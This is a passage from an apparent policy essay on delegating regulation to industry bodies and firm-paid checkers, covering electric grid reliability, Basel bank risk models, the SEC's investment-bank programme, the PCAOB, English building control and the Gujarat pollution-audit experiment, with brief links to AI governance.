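A fault in one electric utility's network can cut off another's customers hundreds of miles away. In 1968, three years after a blackout across the northeastern United States, utilities formed the council that later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The council issued voluntary standards, and compliance relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025).

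By the late 1990s the industry expected this to break down as utilities began to compete with one another. In 1997 a panel set up by the council recommended mandatory standards, independent governance and federal oversight. The council remodeled itself on the securities industry's self-regulatory organizations and led the drafting of legislation to give it power to enforce its standards. Several bills in Congress included the draft text, but none passed.

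On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit more than 50 million people in eight American states and parts of Canada, and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards by several organizations had contributed directly to the blackout. NERC's president later said that voluntary guidelines had worked "very well to a point, but they were not enough" (ElectricNet, 2007).

Congress passed the law in 2005 and, according to First and Faugust, used NERC's language almost verbatim. The law allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify a single body to write reliability standards and enforce them with penalties. FERC would approve the standards and could order changes. FERC certified NERC in July 2006. In March 2007, it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed and left the other 24 pending until it had more information (*Mandatory Reliability Standards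 for the Bulk-Power System*, 2007). It also ordered significant improvements to 56 of the approved standards. The approved standards became mandatory in June 2007.

NERC, an industry body, drafted legislation on its own powers, but there is little evidence that this was capture of the delegation. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires evidence that the law served the industry at the public's expense. NERC's draft exposed utilities to penalties that they had not faced before and put a federal supervisor over NERC itself, much as the SEC supervises FINRA. FERC's response to the first standards also suggests that it was willing to use its authority.

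Enforcement may be a better place to look for capture. First and Faugust describe a gradual move from rigid rules toward a more flexible, risk-based approach, which they consider compatible with strong oversight. Both are lawyers at FERC, so they are judging their own agency's work. Flexibility lets NERC spend less time on trivial violations, but it also leaves more to judgment, which is harder for outsiders to check.

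NERC also received its new authority after its most visible failure, whereas a stage gate would have required a record of success. Congress treated the blackout as evidence that NERC had too little power. That was reasonable, since NERC's record with standards it could not enforce was little evidence of how well it would enforce them. But the American grid therefore offers no example of an industry body that earned more authority by passing a test.

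In an article for the think tank CEPA, Christopher Covino nevertheless recommends NERC as a model for AI and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, could grow into a similar body. He concedes that the grid's system took decades to evolve. Mandatory standards came 39 years after the council was founded, and Congress acted only after a disaster.

### Which conditions separated the cases

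Shared exposure to one member's accident helps explain why these bodies exist. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members mainly in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. But exposure alone doesn't make such a body effective. Electric utilities were more directly exposed to one another's mistakes than chemical companies were, yet several broke the standards in 2003. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost of one firm's failure, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

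It also matters how one firm's failures harm the others. In chemicals, one firm's pollution hurt the others mainly through their shared reputation, and King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect that reputation by improving public perception without reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities had more at stake, because they needed the government's permission to operate and the public's reaction to Three Mile Island had stopped the industry from expanding for three decades. They were also few enough that all their chief executives could meet in one room. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists the small number of sites and owners among the features that would make INPO hard to copy in the oil industry.

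The cases differ more sharply in their sanctions. The owner of a badly run nuclear plant could face higher insurance premiums and, in the worst case, lose its insurance cover or its permission to operate. A chemical company could lose only its association membership, and the association had never expelled a member. NERC could not impose penalties until 2007. INPO's strongest sanctions depended on the insurer and the NRC, so an industry that copied only its peer inspections would be copying the weaker part of the system.

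The oil industry shows why it also helps to separate safety work from lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbyist, wrote technical standards for drilling, and the Interior Department adopted many of them as regulations. The oil spill commission found that the institute's lobbying role compromised its standards, which industry officials described as the "lowest common denominator" that almost every company could already meet. For years the institute also resisted a federal proposal to make safety management systems mandatory. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. That difference can't be attributed to the institute alone, but it suggests that the danger was not simply inherent in drilling.

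INPO works only on nuclear safety. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, by contrast, was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, and was still strongly committed to that goal when it ran Responsible Care.

The remaining condition is a regulator that keeps inspecting. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when the facilities had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

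King and Lenox emphasize penalties, while Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* summarizes the newer finding as the greater importance of regulators' "watchful eyes". It also quotes a scholar who says there is plenty of evidence that large penalties improve compliance. The two findings are compatible if penalties matter most for firms that would otherwise ignore their promises. Responsible Care attracted relatively heavy polluters, graded them on their own reports and never penalized them, so it relied on the goodwill of firms that probably had the least.

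The finding about inspection complicates staged delegation. A delegate that performs well normally earns less frequent inspection. But if it performed well partly because it was closely inspected, its good record is weaker evidence of how it will behave with less inspection.

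## Banks' own risk models since 1996: delegation with numerical gates

Bank supervisors have delegated a narrower task than the NASD and INPO took on. They still write the rules and punish violations, but since the late 1990s they have let large banks measure their own risks, and those measurements largely determine how much capital the banks must hold. The supervisors set numerical tests for the banks' models, so outsiders can calculate how likely a bad model was to pass.

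### Why measuring risk sets the capital requirement

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Owners usually want the bank to hold less of it, because borrowing more can raise the return on each dollar they put in. Regulators therefore set a minimum. They multiply each asset's value by a risk weight, add up the results, and require capital equal to a share of the total, traditionally 8 percent. A $100 loan needs $8 of capital if its weight is 100 percent, but only $4 if its weight is 50 percent.

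The international version of these rules comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators whose members write its standards into national law. In April 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the danger of losing money when the prices of traded assets move. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee described its revised proposal of 1995 as a response to that request, and adopted the change in 1996.

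The industry thus asked for the delegation and got it. That alone isn't capture, since many banks already used such models every day to manage their own trading, and the Committee also attached a test.

### The 1996 test for trading models

A bank's trading model produces a daily figure called value-at-risk, the loss the bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days if it leaves its positions unchanged. At a confidence level of 99 percent, a one-day value-at-risk of $10 million means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not measure how much more the bank might lose on that day.

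The 1996 rules required capital of at least three times value-at-risk, calculated over ten days. A bank could therefore save capital by using a model that understated its losses. To discourage this, the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) told supervisors to compare each bank's one-day value-at-risk with its actual results. Every quarter they were to count the "exceptions", the days in the past year when the bank lost more than its value-at-risk. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate 99 percent model should produce about 2.5 exceptions.

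The Committee divided the possible counts into three zones. Its probability tables also allow a comparison between an accurate model and two that cover too few days:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance for an accurate model (99% of days covered) | Chance for a model covering 98% | Chance for a model covering 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
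| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.40, 3.50, 3.65, 3.75 or 3.85 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | under 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

The increases in the multiplier were meant to bring capital back up to the 99 percent standard. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model covers only 98 percent of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, the loss at the 99 percent level is about 1.14 times the loss at the 98 percent level. Multiplying 3 by 1.14 gives roughly 3.4, which is the multiplier for five exceptions. The Committee knew that real markets produce more extreme losses than the bell curve predicts, and allowed for this when it set the increments.

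A higher multiplier partly reverses the delegation, because the bank keeps its model but loses some of the capital savings. In the yellow zone, supervisors were to presume that an increase was due unless the bank could show otherwise. In the red zone, the increase was supposed to be automatic. If the model had severe basic faults, the supervisor could also consider withdrawing permission to use it for capital purposes.

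This test is more precise than anything in the securities or nuclear cases, but one year of data can't reliably separate good models from bad ones. A model that covers 97 percent of days instead of the required 99 understates value-at-risk by about a fifth, assuming a normal distribution, and still has a 13 percent chance of ending the year in the green zone. A stricter threshold would have caught more bad models but also penalized more good ones. The Committee chose graduated penalties because no single threshold kept both errors low.

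### What happens when every model fails at once

The test worked best for identifying a single bad model in a normal market. In the financial crisis of 2007–09, many models failed together. The 1996 framework allowed supervisors to waive even the red-zone increase after a "major regime shift" in markets, though only in the most extraordinary circumstances. It is unclear how consistently supervisors raised multipliers during the crisis.

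Even strict enforcement would have had a limited effect, because the largest penalty raised the requirement by only a third. A model calibrated on calm years could understate crisis losses by far more than that. The penalty also came after the losses, when banks had less capital and would have found it hard to raise more, so a supervisor who enforced it risked making the crisis worse.

American agencies later required banks to add a value-at-risk figure calibrated to a period of significant financial stress, introduced a capital charge for default risk, and revised the backtesting requirements, Compliance Week reported. But pressure to relax the penalty in a crisis remained. When markets fell in early 2020, the Bank of England let banks offset the extra capital that new exceptions would have required, and the European Central Bank temporarily lowered another part of the multiplier.

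### Basel II: a parallel run and falling floors

In 2004 the Committee extended the use of models to credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay, which is the main risk for most banks. Under this framework, known as Basel II, a bank could estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. In the more advanced version, it also estimated how much it would lose in a default. A formula set by regulators then converted these estimates into risk weights.

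The Committee planned the transfer in stages. Before switching, a bank had to calculate its capital requirement under both the old and new rules. After the switch, the requirement could not drop below a floor. In the basic version, the floor was 95 percent of the amount under the old rules in the first year, 90 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. The advanced version started a year later, with a floor of 90 percent. American regulators planned a slower transfer, with a parallel run of four quarters followed by floors of 95, 90 and 85 percent, each lasting at least a year.

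Because both calculations covered the same loans, this was a closer comparison than the alternate weeks at Boeing. But it measured only how much capital a bank would save, not how many borrowers would eventually default. The international floors also fell on set dates, so a bank could get more freedom without showing that its earlier estimates had proved accurate.

The Committee had planned to reduce the protection the floors provided, but it had reserved the option of keeping them longer and did so in 2009. In the United States, Congress added a permanent floor in 2010, based on the standard rules, which limits what a bank can gain from using its own model. The largest banks now calculate their capital ratios twice, once with a standard formula and once with their own models, and the stricter result applies, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce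 Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026).

### What German loan records revealed

Credit models are harder for supervisors to check than trading models. A trading desk produces a result every day, whereas a one-year default forecast takes a year to test, and defaults cluster in recessions. A year of loan results therefore contains much less independent evidence than 250 days of trading.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig carried out such a check in *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), using detailed records of individual loans in Germany. German banks introduced their models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the new approach with loans still under the standard one. They could also compare the default probabilities that banks reported to regulators with the defaults that followed.

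In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' default estimates were systematically too low, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank predicted that 2 percent of its borrowers would default, for example, 2.5 to 3 percent would actually do so. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans but significantly lower risk weights, so banks needed less capital for the riskier loans.

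The low risk estimates could have been honest errors, since Germany introduced the models shortly before a severe recession and estimates based on better years would have been too low. But banks charged higher interest rates on the loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests that they recognized the extra risk when they set prices. The published study also found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it, a pattern that honest errors would not normally follow.

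As with IndyMac's backdated capital, the banks could benefit without any change to the rule. Large banks also gained at the expense of smaller ones, which may fit Stigler's theory of regulation.

These results come from one country and don't show that every bank manipulated its estimates. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude more generally that large banks often used their discretion over models to reduce capital requirements. They also find that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant, which qualifies Reiss's case for close ties. They favor simpler requirements such as a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of their risk.

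### The SEC's programme for investment banks, 2004–08

The SEC's 2004 bargain with the investment banks, which Kwak criticizes, was called the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. The SEC directly supervised five groups under it: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. This differed from supervising the exchanges because SEC staff had to judge the finances of global firms themselves.

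Joining was voluntary. If a firm joined, its brokerage arm was exempt from the SEC's standard capital rule and could use mathematical models instead. In exchange, the parent company accepted supervision of the whole group. It had to document its risk controls, report regularly on its finances, keep a capital ratio of at least 10 percent by Basel standards, and hold enough cash and other resources to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. Firms joined for the better capital treatment and because the European Union would have restricted their European operations unless an American regulator supervised the whole group.

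In March 2008 Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders and had to sell itself to JP Morgan with emergency support from the Federal Reserve. The SEC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, reported in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) that Bear Stearns had collapsed despite meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The Inspector General concluded that this raised serious questions about whether the requirements were adequate.

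The SEC had also been careless about admitting firms to the programme. It approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before its staff had finished inspecting them. When the Inspector General recommended that staff complete inspections before admitting any more firms, the division in charge disagreed. The programme's rules required outside auditors to review the firms' risk controls, but SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do this work, even though the staff had no authority to change the requirement.

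Only about 13 people monitored the firms, in teams of three, and another seven carried out inspections. The staff still noticed important problems at Bear Stearns. The firm held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed, its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages and worked too close to the traders, and it had failed to update its models as conditions changed. But the staff didn't make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing.

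The programme set no limit on leverage, the amount of borrowing relative to capital. The older rule had offered firms two ways to comply, only one of which limited debt to 15 times net capital, though critics often describe the programme as removing a strict cap. The Inspector General didn't attribute Bear Stearns' collapse to any particular failure of oversight, and didn't independently check the firm's capital figures. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, maintained that Bear Stearns had been well capitalized and had collapsed because of a sudden loss of confidence.

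Cox closed the programme on 26 September 2008, saying the previous six months had shown that "voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. By the time the SEC ended this delegation, Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving under the Federal Reserve. No investment bank groups remained for the SEC to supervise, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*.

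Cox's explanation is incomplete. The voluntary terms may have weakened the SEC's position, but they didn't force it to approve firms before finishing inspections or to accept internal audits. The Inspector General's evidence suggests that the SEC failed to use the powers and information it had. It doesn't establish that the firms caused this failure, so it doesn't prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

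### The output floor and the banks' reply

After the crisis, the Basel Committee partly reversed the delegation. Its final Basel III standards, agreed in 2017, include an output floor. A bank that uses its own models must count at least 72.5 percent of the risk-weighted assets that the standard formulas would produce. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Basel II's floors were designed to fall as banks gained experience with their models, but this one rises as it is phased in and then stays in place.

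The floor limits how much a bank can gain by underreporting risk, even if supervisors never detect it. Supervisors no longer have to decide whether a particular model understates risk, so the floor also restricts banks whose low figures are correct.

Banks and some regulators reply that fixed formulas measure risk poorly. The current American formula, for example, gives corporate loans a flat weight of 100 percent, so a loan to a very safe company requires as much capital as a loan to a struggling one. This gives a bank that wants a higher return on its capital a reason to lend to the struggling company, which pays more interest. A leverage ratio creates the same incentive across all assets.

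Formulas can also push lending out of banks. In ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators field lawmaker questions on Basel endgame, stablecoins* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blames the standard American treatment of mortgages for banks' retreat from mortgage lending. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that American regulators want to discourage such business from moving outside the regulated banking sector.

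The reply is a good argument against crude formulas, but it doesn't rebut the German evidence. Even if a model can measure risk more accurately than a formula, a bank may still have reasons to report a number that is too low. A bad formula at least applies the same published weights to every bank, whereas an outsider would need confidential loan data to detect a biased model. Regulators can also make formulas more detailed without handing risk measurement back to the banks.

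### Where the reversal stands in late 2026

The United States has been moving in that direction for credit risk. *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2023), a draft from the three federal banking agencies (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC), would have eliminated most internal models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from failures such as fraud or broken systems) and introduced an output floor. Some big banks said the draft would raise their capital requirements by as much as 20 percent. They threatened to sue and campaigned against it, winning over many lawmakers and dividing the regulators, according to Zawya's *Wall Street's bank capital victory in sight but hurdles remain*.

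The agencies replaced the draft in March 2026. The new proposal would remove internal models for credit and operational risk, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). It would also replace the flat weight on corporate loans and assign a weight of 65 percent to loans to companies judged to be investment-grade. The largest banks would no longer calculate their requirements by two methods and apply the stricter result.

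With a supervisor's approval, banks could still use models to measure market risk for individual trading desks. The proposal replaces value-at-risk with expected shortfall, which averages losses on the worst days and so includes some that value-at-risk leaves out. But it drops the output floor for market risk and caps the capital requirement at the standard formula's figure. A bank could therefore hold less capital than the formula requires if its approved model gives a lower figure, but it would not have to hold more.

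The agencies are therefore taking back credit modelling, where results arrive slowly and the German study found underreporting, and keeping models where daily trading data allow a better test. That division makes sense, but the missing floor is harder to justify on the same grounds, since a model can pass backtesting even when it understates losses considerably. The proposal isn't simply a concession to trading banks, though, because the agencies expect it to increase market-risk-weighted assets by about 20 percent.

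Together with related changes to other capital rules, the package would reduce the core capital requirement for the largest banks by about 4.8 percent, or $42.1 billion. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against it, counted more than 20 ways in which it materially weakened the Basel standard and warned of an international "race to the bottom". The industry's intent and actions are easy to document. Whether it captured the outcome depends on whether the 2023 draft was closer to the public interest, and Barr and Bowman disagree about that.

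Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

The European Union has gone further with the floor. It began phasing in the floor at 50 percent in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5 percent in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans until the end of 2032. In July 2026, however, the European Commission said that delays and deviations in other major jurisdictions had increased concerns about European banks' competitiveness, according to Mondaq's *Commission Communication On The Competitiveness Of The Banking Sector* (2026). The Commission plans to propose legislation in the first quarter of 2027. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that, of the options for changing the floor, making the temporary relief permanent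 would give banks the biggest reduction by 2033.

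## Checkers paid by the firms they check: auditors and building inspectors

A government that distrusts a bank's own risk figures can require an outsider to check them, but in many markets the firm chooses and pays the outsider. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

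Checkers paid by the firms they check have a reason to be lenient, because a client they fail may switch to a rival and a reputation for passing clients attracts business. The arrangement also rewards careless work, because a client who only wants a certificate has no reason to pay for thorough measurements. Licensing, lawsuits and concern for reputation discourage both, but they usually matter only if someone discovers that a report was wrong.

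The conflict can distort a report even if nobody takes a bribe. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

### American auditors and the board that inspects them

American companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts that an independent auditor has examined. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely policed these auditors itself. From 1977 its main professional body ran a peer review programme in which one audit firm examined another's procedures every three years. The profession also funded the Public Oversight Board that supervised the programme.

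Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. In February 2001 Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep the client. According to an internal memorandum that Congress later released, they considered the risks in Enron's accounting, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to stay.

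Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Around the same time Deloitte, a rival firm, completed its peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained. The fees show how much Andersen might have lost by refusing to approve Enron's accounts, but not why it approved them, since a client can also deceive an honest auditor.

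Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after a second huge accounting fraud, at WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. The SEC appoints the board's five members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff preparing in case PCAOB is eliminated*. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't cut its funding by withdrawing support.

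The profession thus lost most of its authority over audits of public companies, but the conflict of interest in how auditors are paid changed much less. The Act moved the hiring of the auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, and limited the other services an auditor may sell to the same client. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favor of making companies change auditors periodically, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the idea.

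### Attempts to absorb or shrink the board

In spring 2025, the House Financial Services Committee voted 30–22 along party lines, with Republicans in favor, to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC (CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB*, 2025). The full House included the plan in its tax bill, with a one-year deadline for the transfer (Accounting Today's *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*). A Senate draft would also have barred the SEC from using its transaction fees to pay for the extra staff (Bloomberg Law's *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees*, 2025).

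The plan failed because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled on 19 June that the provision would need 60 votes, under a rule that keeps non-budgetary measures out of budget bills (Flook, in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*).

Abolishing the PCAOB would have brought a private body's work back under a public agency, the SEC, but the SEC might have done less of it. The SEC requested an extra $100 million in case it took over the work, although its chairman, Paul Atkins, expected to ask for more, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*. The PCAOB's budget that year was about $400 million. SEC staffing had also fallen 18 percent, which federal auditors blamed on attrition and job cuts, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* (2026). CFO Dive reported that Erica Williams, who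 then chaired the PCAOB, warned that inspections could suffer for years while the SEC set up a new programme.

The SEC has since made the board smaller and replaced most of its members. In January 2026 it cut the board's budget by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million and the chairman's pay by 52 percent (SEC, 2026). Atkins argued that the fee works as a tax on public companies and that oversight shouldn't burden businesses excessively. The new chairman, Jim Logothetis, retired in 2019 after forty years at the audit firm EY (SEC, 2026). Sarbanes-Oxley allows this, because it reserves two of the board's five seats for current or former certified accountants and bars them from the other three.

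In March the SEC began hiring managers for its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) sees this as a sign that the SEC may replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer against auditors. There is a reasonable case for this, because the law makes the PCAOB keep its investigations confidential until it settles or decides them, and the SEC's chief accountant says audit firms "slow roll" their cases to postpone disclosure for years.

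The board has also begun to loosen its own rules. In 2024 it required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems, but it has now proposed to rescind that requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The board still exists, and at the start of October it updated its agenda for new standards after its first public comment period on the subject (Hagy (2026), *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

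Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, says audit firms are upset because the board's inspectors found very significant problems in their work. That would give the firms a motive to weaken the board, but a motive alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Atkins would also dispute that the changes harm investors.

### Building inspectors in England

Building control in England is the official check that construction work meets the Building Regulations. The Building Act 1984 let private "approved inspectors" compete with local authorities to provide it, so a developer could choose who checked a project. Local authorities kept the duty to enforce the rules.

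The private role grew in steps. According to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government appointed to review the system, the National House Building Council became the first approved inspector in 1986 and was the only one for years. The industry objected to the monopoly, and a register for other inspectors opened in 1997. In 2012–13 the government removed several requirements for builders to notify the local authority at key stages of construction. The panel's history gives efficiency, choice and deregulation as reasons for widening the private role. It describes no point at which private inspectors had to show that they had done the work well before their role expanded.

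On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding that contractors had added during a recent refurbishment. The building inspectors for that project worked for the local council, which also owned the tower, so the fire is weak evidence that private inspectors are worse than public ones.

The public inquiry's final report, published in 2024, nevertheless criticized competition in building control. It found that approved inspectors had a "commercial incentive to acquire and retain clients", which conflicted with their role as guardians of the public interest. Local authorities faced a similar conflict because they competed for the same clients. Many people in the industry had come to regard building control mainly as a source of advice and help. The government accepted all the inquiry's findings in February 2025 (UK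 government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report*).

By then Parliament had taken back part of the task. The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator, which is now the building control authority for higher-risk buildings, mainly tall blocks of flats, so developers of those buildings can no longer choose their checker. The Act also required every building inspector to register individually. For most other buildings, developers still choose between their local authority and about 80 private companies.

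The panel reported on 20 May 2026 that competition still drives down fees and scrutiny. It heard that inspectors visited some standard houses only on completion, when they could no longer detect structural defects. Private inspectors can't issue formal notices to stop or correct unsafe work, so they have to hand the project back to the local authority. They lose the client when they do, and the panel heard that some delay for that reason.

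Local authorities must also take over projects when a private inspection company fails, as the Assent Group did. Many lack the staff to absorb the work, and some no longer have enough people to use the legal right to do building control that they have always kept. The regulator's data suggest the country is already about 2,000 inspectors short, and the regulator expects another 1,500 to retire by 2035.

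The panel's chair, Judith Hackitt, wrote that nobody designing a system from first principles would let builders choose their own regulator. The panel recommends that larger public bodies eventually assign each project a checker based on risk, competence and capacity. Private companies could still do much of the inspection. During the transition, builders could state a preference, but the public body would decide.

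In the meantime, the panel would let private inspectors issue compliance and stop notices themselves. An inspector could then act against a builder without giving up the project. But as long as builders choose their inspectors, a builder who received a notice could pick someone else for the next project.

The panel admits that its plan adds layers of oversight and could destabilize a strained system if the government moves too fast. In the UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), ministers accepted the panel's overall diagnosis but committed only to further analysis and, where required, consultation. Tresham, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that ministers are also considering how building control should interact with a planned single construction regulator.

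The government has also used the conflict-of-interest argument to keep some work in the private sector. The inquiry wanted the new regulator to test and certify construction products. Ministers refused, arguing that the regulator would be policing its own compliance with rules it had set, according to Osborne Clarke's *The Built Environment*. Private companies will keep that job, although the inquiry strongly criticized how they did it.

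### The Gujarat experiment

The English panel pointed to bad incentives but had no comparison group to show what would happen if someone else chose the checker. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan created such a group in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the scheme's safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

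The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
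- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges recheck some plants audited under the old rules. For particulates, an important air pollutant, auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, while the back-checks found 19 percent in that range. Duflo and colleagues considered whether the industry might have captured the standard itself,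 so that plants could narrowly meet it. They ruled this out as the explanation for the auditors' reports because the back-checks showed that the plants' real emissions did not cluster just below the limit.

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced such readings by about 80 percent. Some misreporting continued. Auditors still reported 39 percent of plants as just under the particulate limit, while back-checks found only 14 percent there.

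Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution where they didn't depend on the plant for their fee. So the difference can't be explained just by better auditors moving to the new scheme.

Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings) lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of this was water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules enlarged the estimate. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

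The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases below one and a half times the limit, so honest reports gave moderate violators little reason to clean up.

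### What other supervisors could copy

The experiment tested all four parts together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. It therefore can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or whether central payment would help if plants still chose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If only pay rose, auditors could take the money without changing how they audit, and a reputation for leniency would still help them get rehired if back-checks were the only reform.

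Some evidence suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

Assignment and central payment are the easiest parts to copy, because they don't depend on what the checker measures. A supervisor needs a list of competent checkers and a levy on the firms. The experiment paid auditors with money raised for the study, so it didn't test a levy, but the PCAOB's fee shows that a government can collect one. England's panel proposes a similar system, with independent allocation and set fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for alternatives that make AI auditors less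 dependent on the companies they audit. The licensed regulators in Hadfield and Clark's scheme would face the same problem, since companies would buy their services.

Random assignment is harder where a checker needs years to learn a client's business, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors. Random assignment also does little good if only a handful of firms can do the work and most of them sell something else to the client.

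Back-checks need a result that a second person can measure independently soon after the first check. A supervisor can take another water sample from the same outlet, but a second accountant may honestly disagree about the value of a complicated contract. An inspector can re-check a building's fire barriers only until the builders close the wall.

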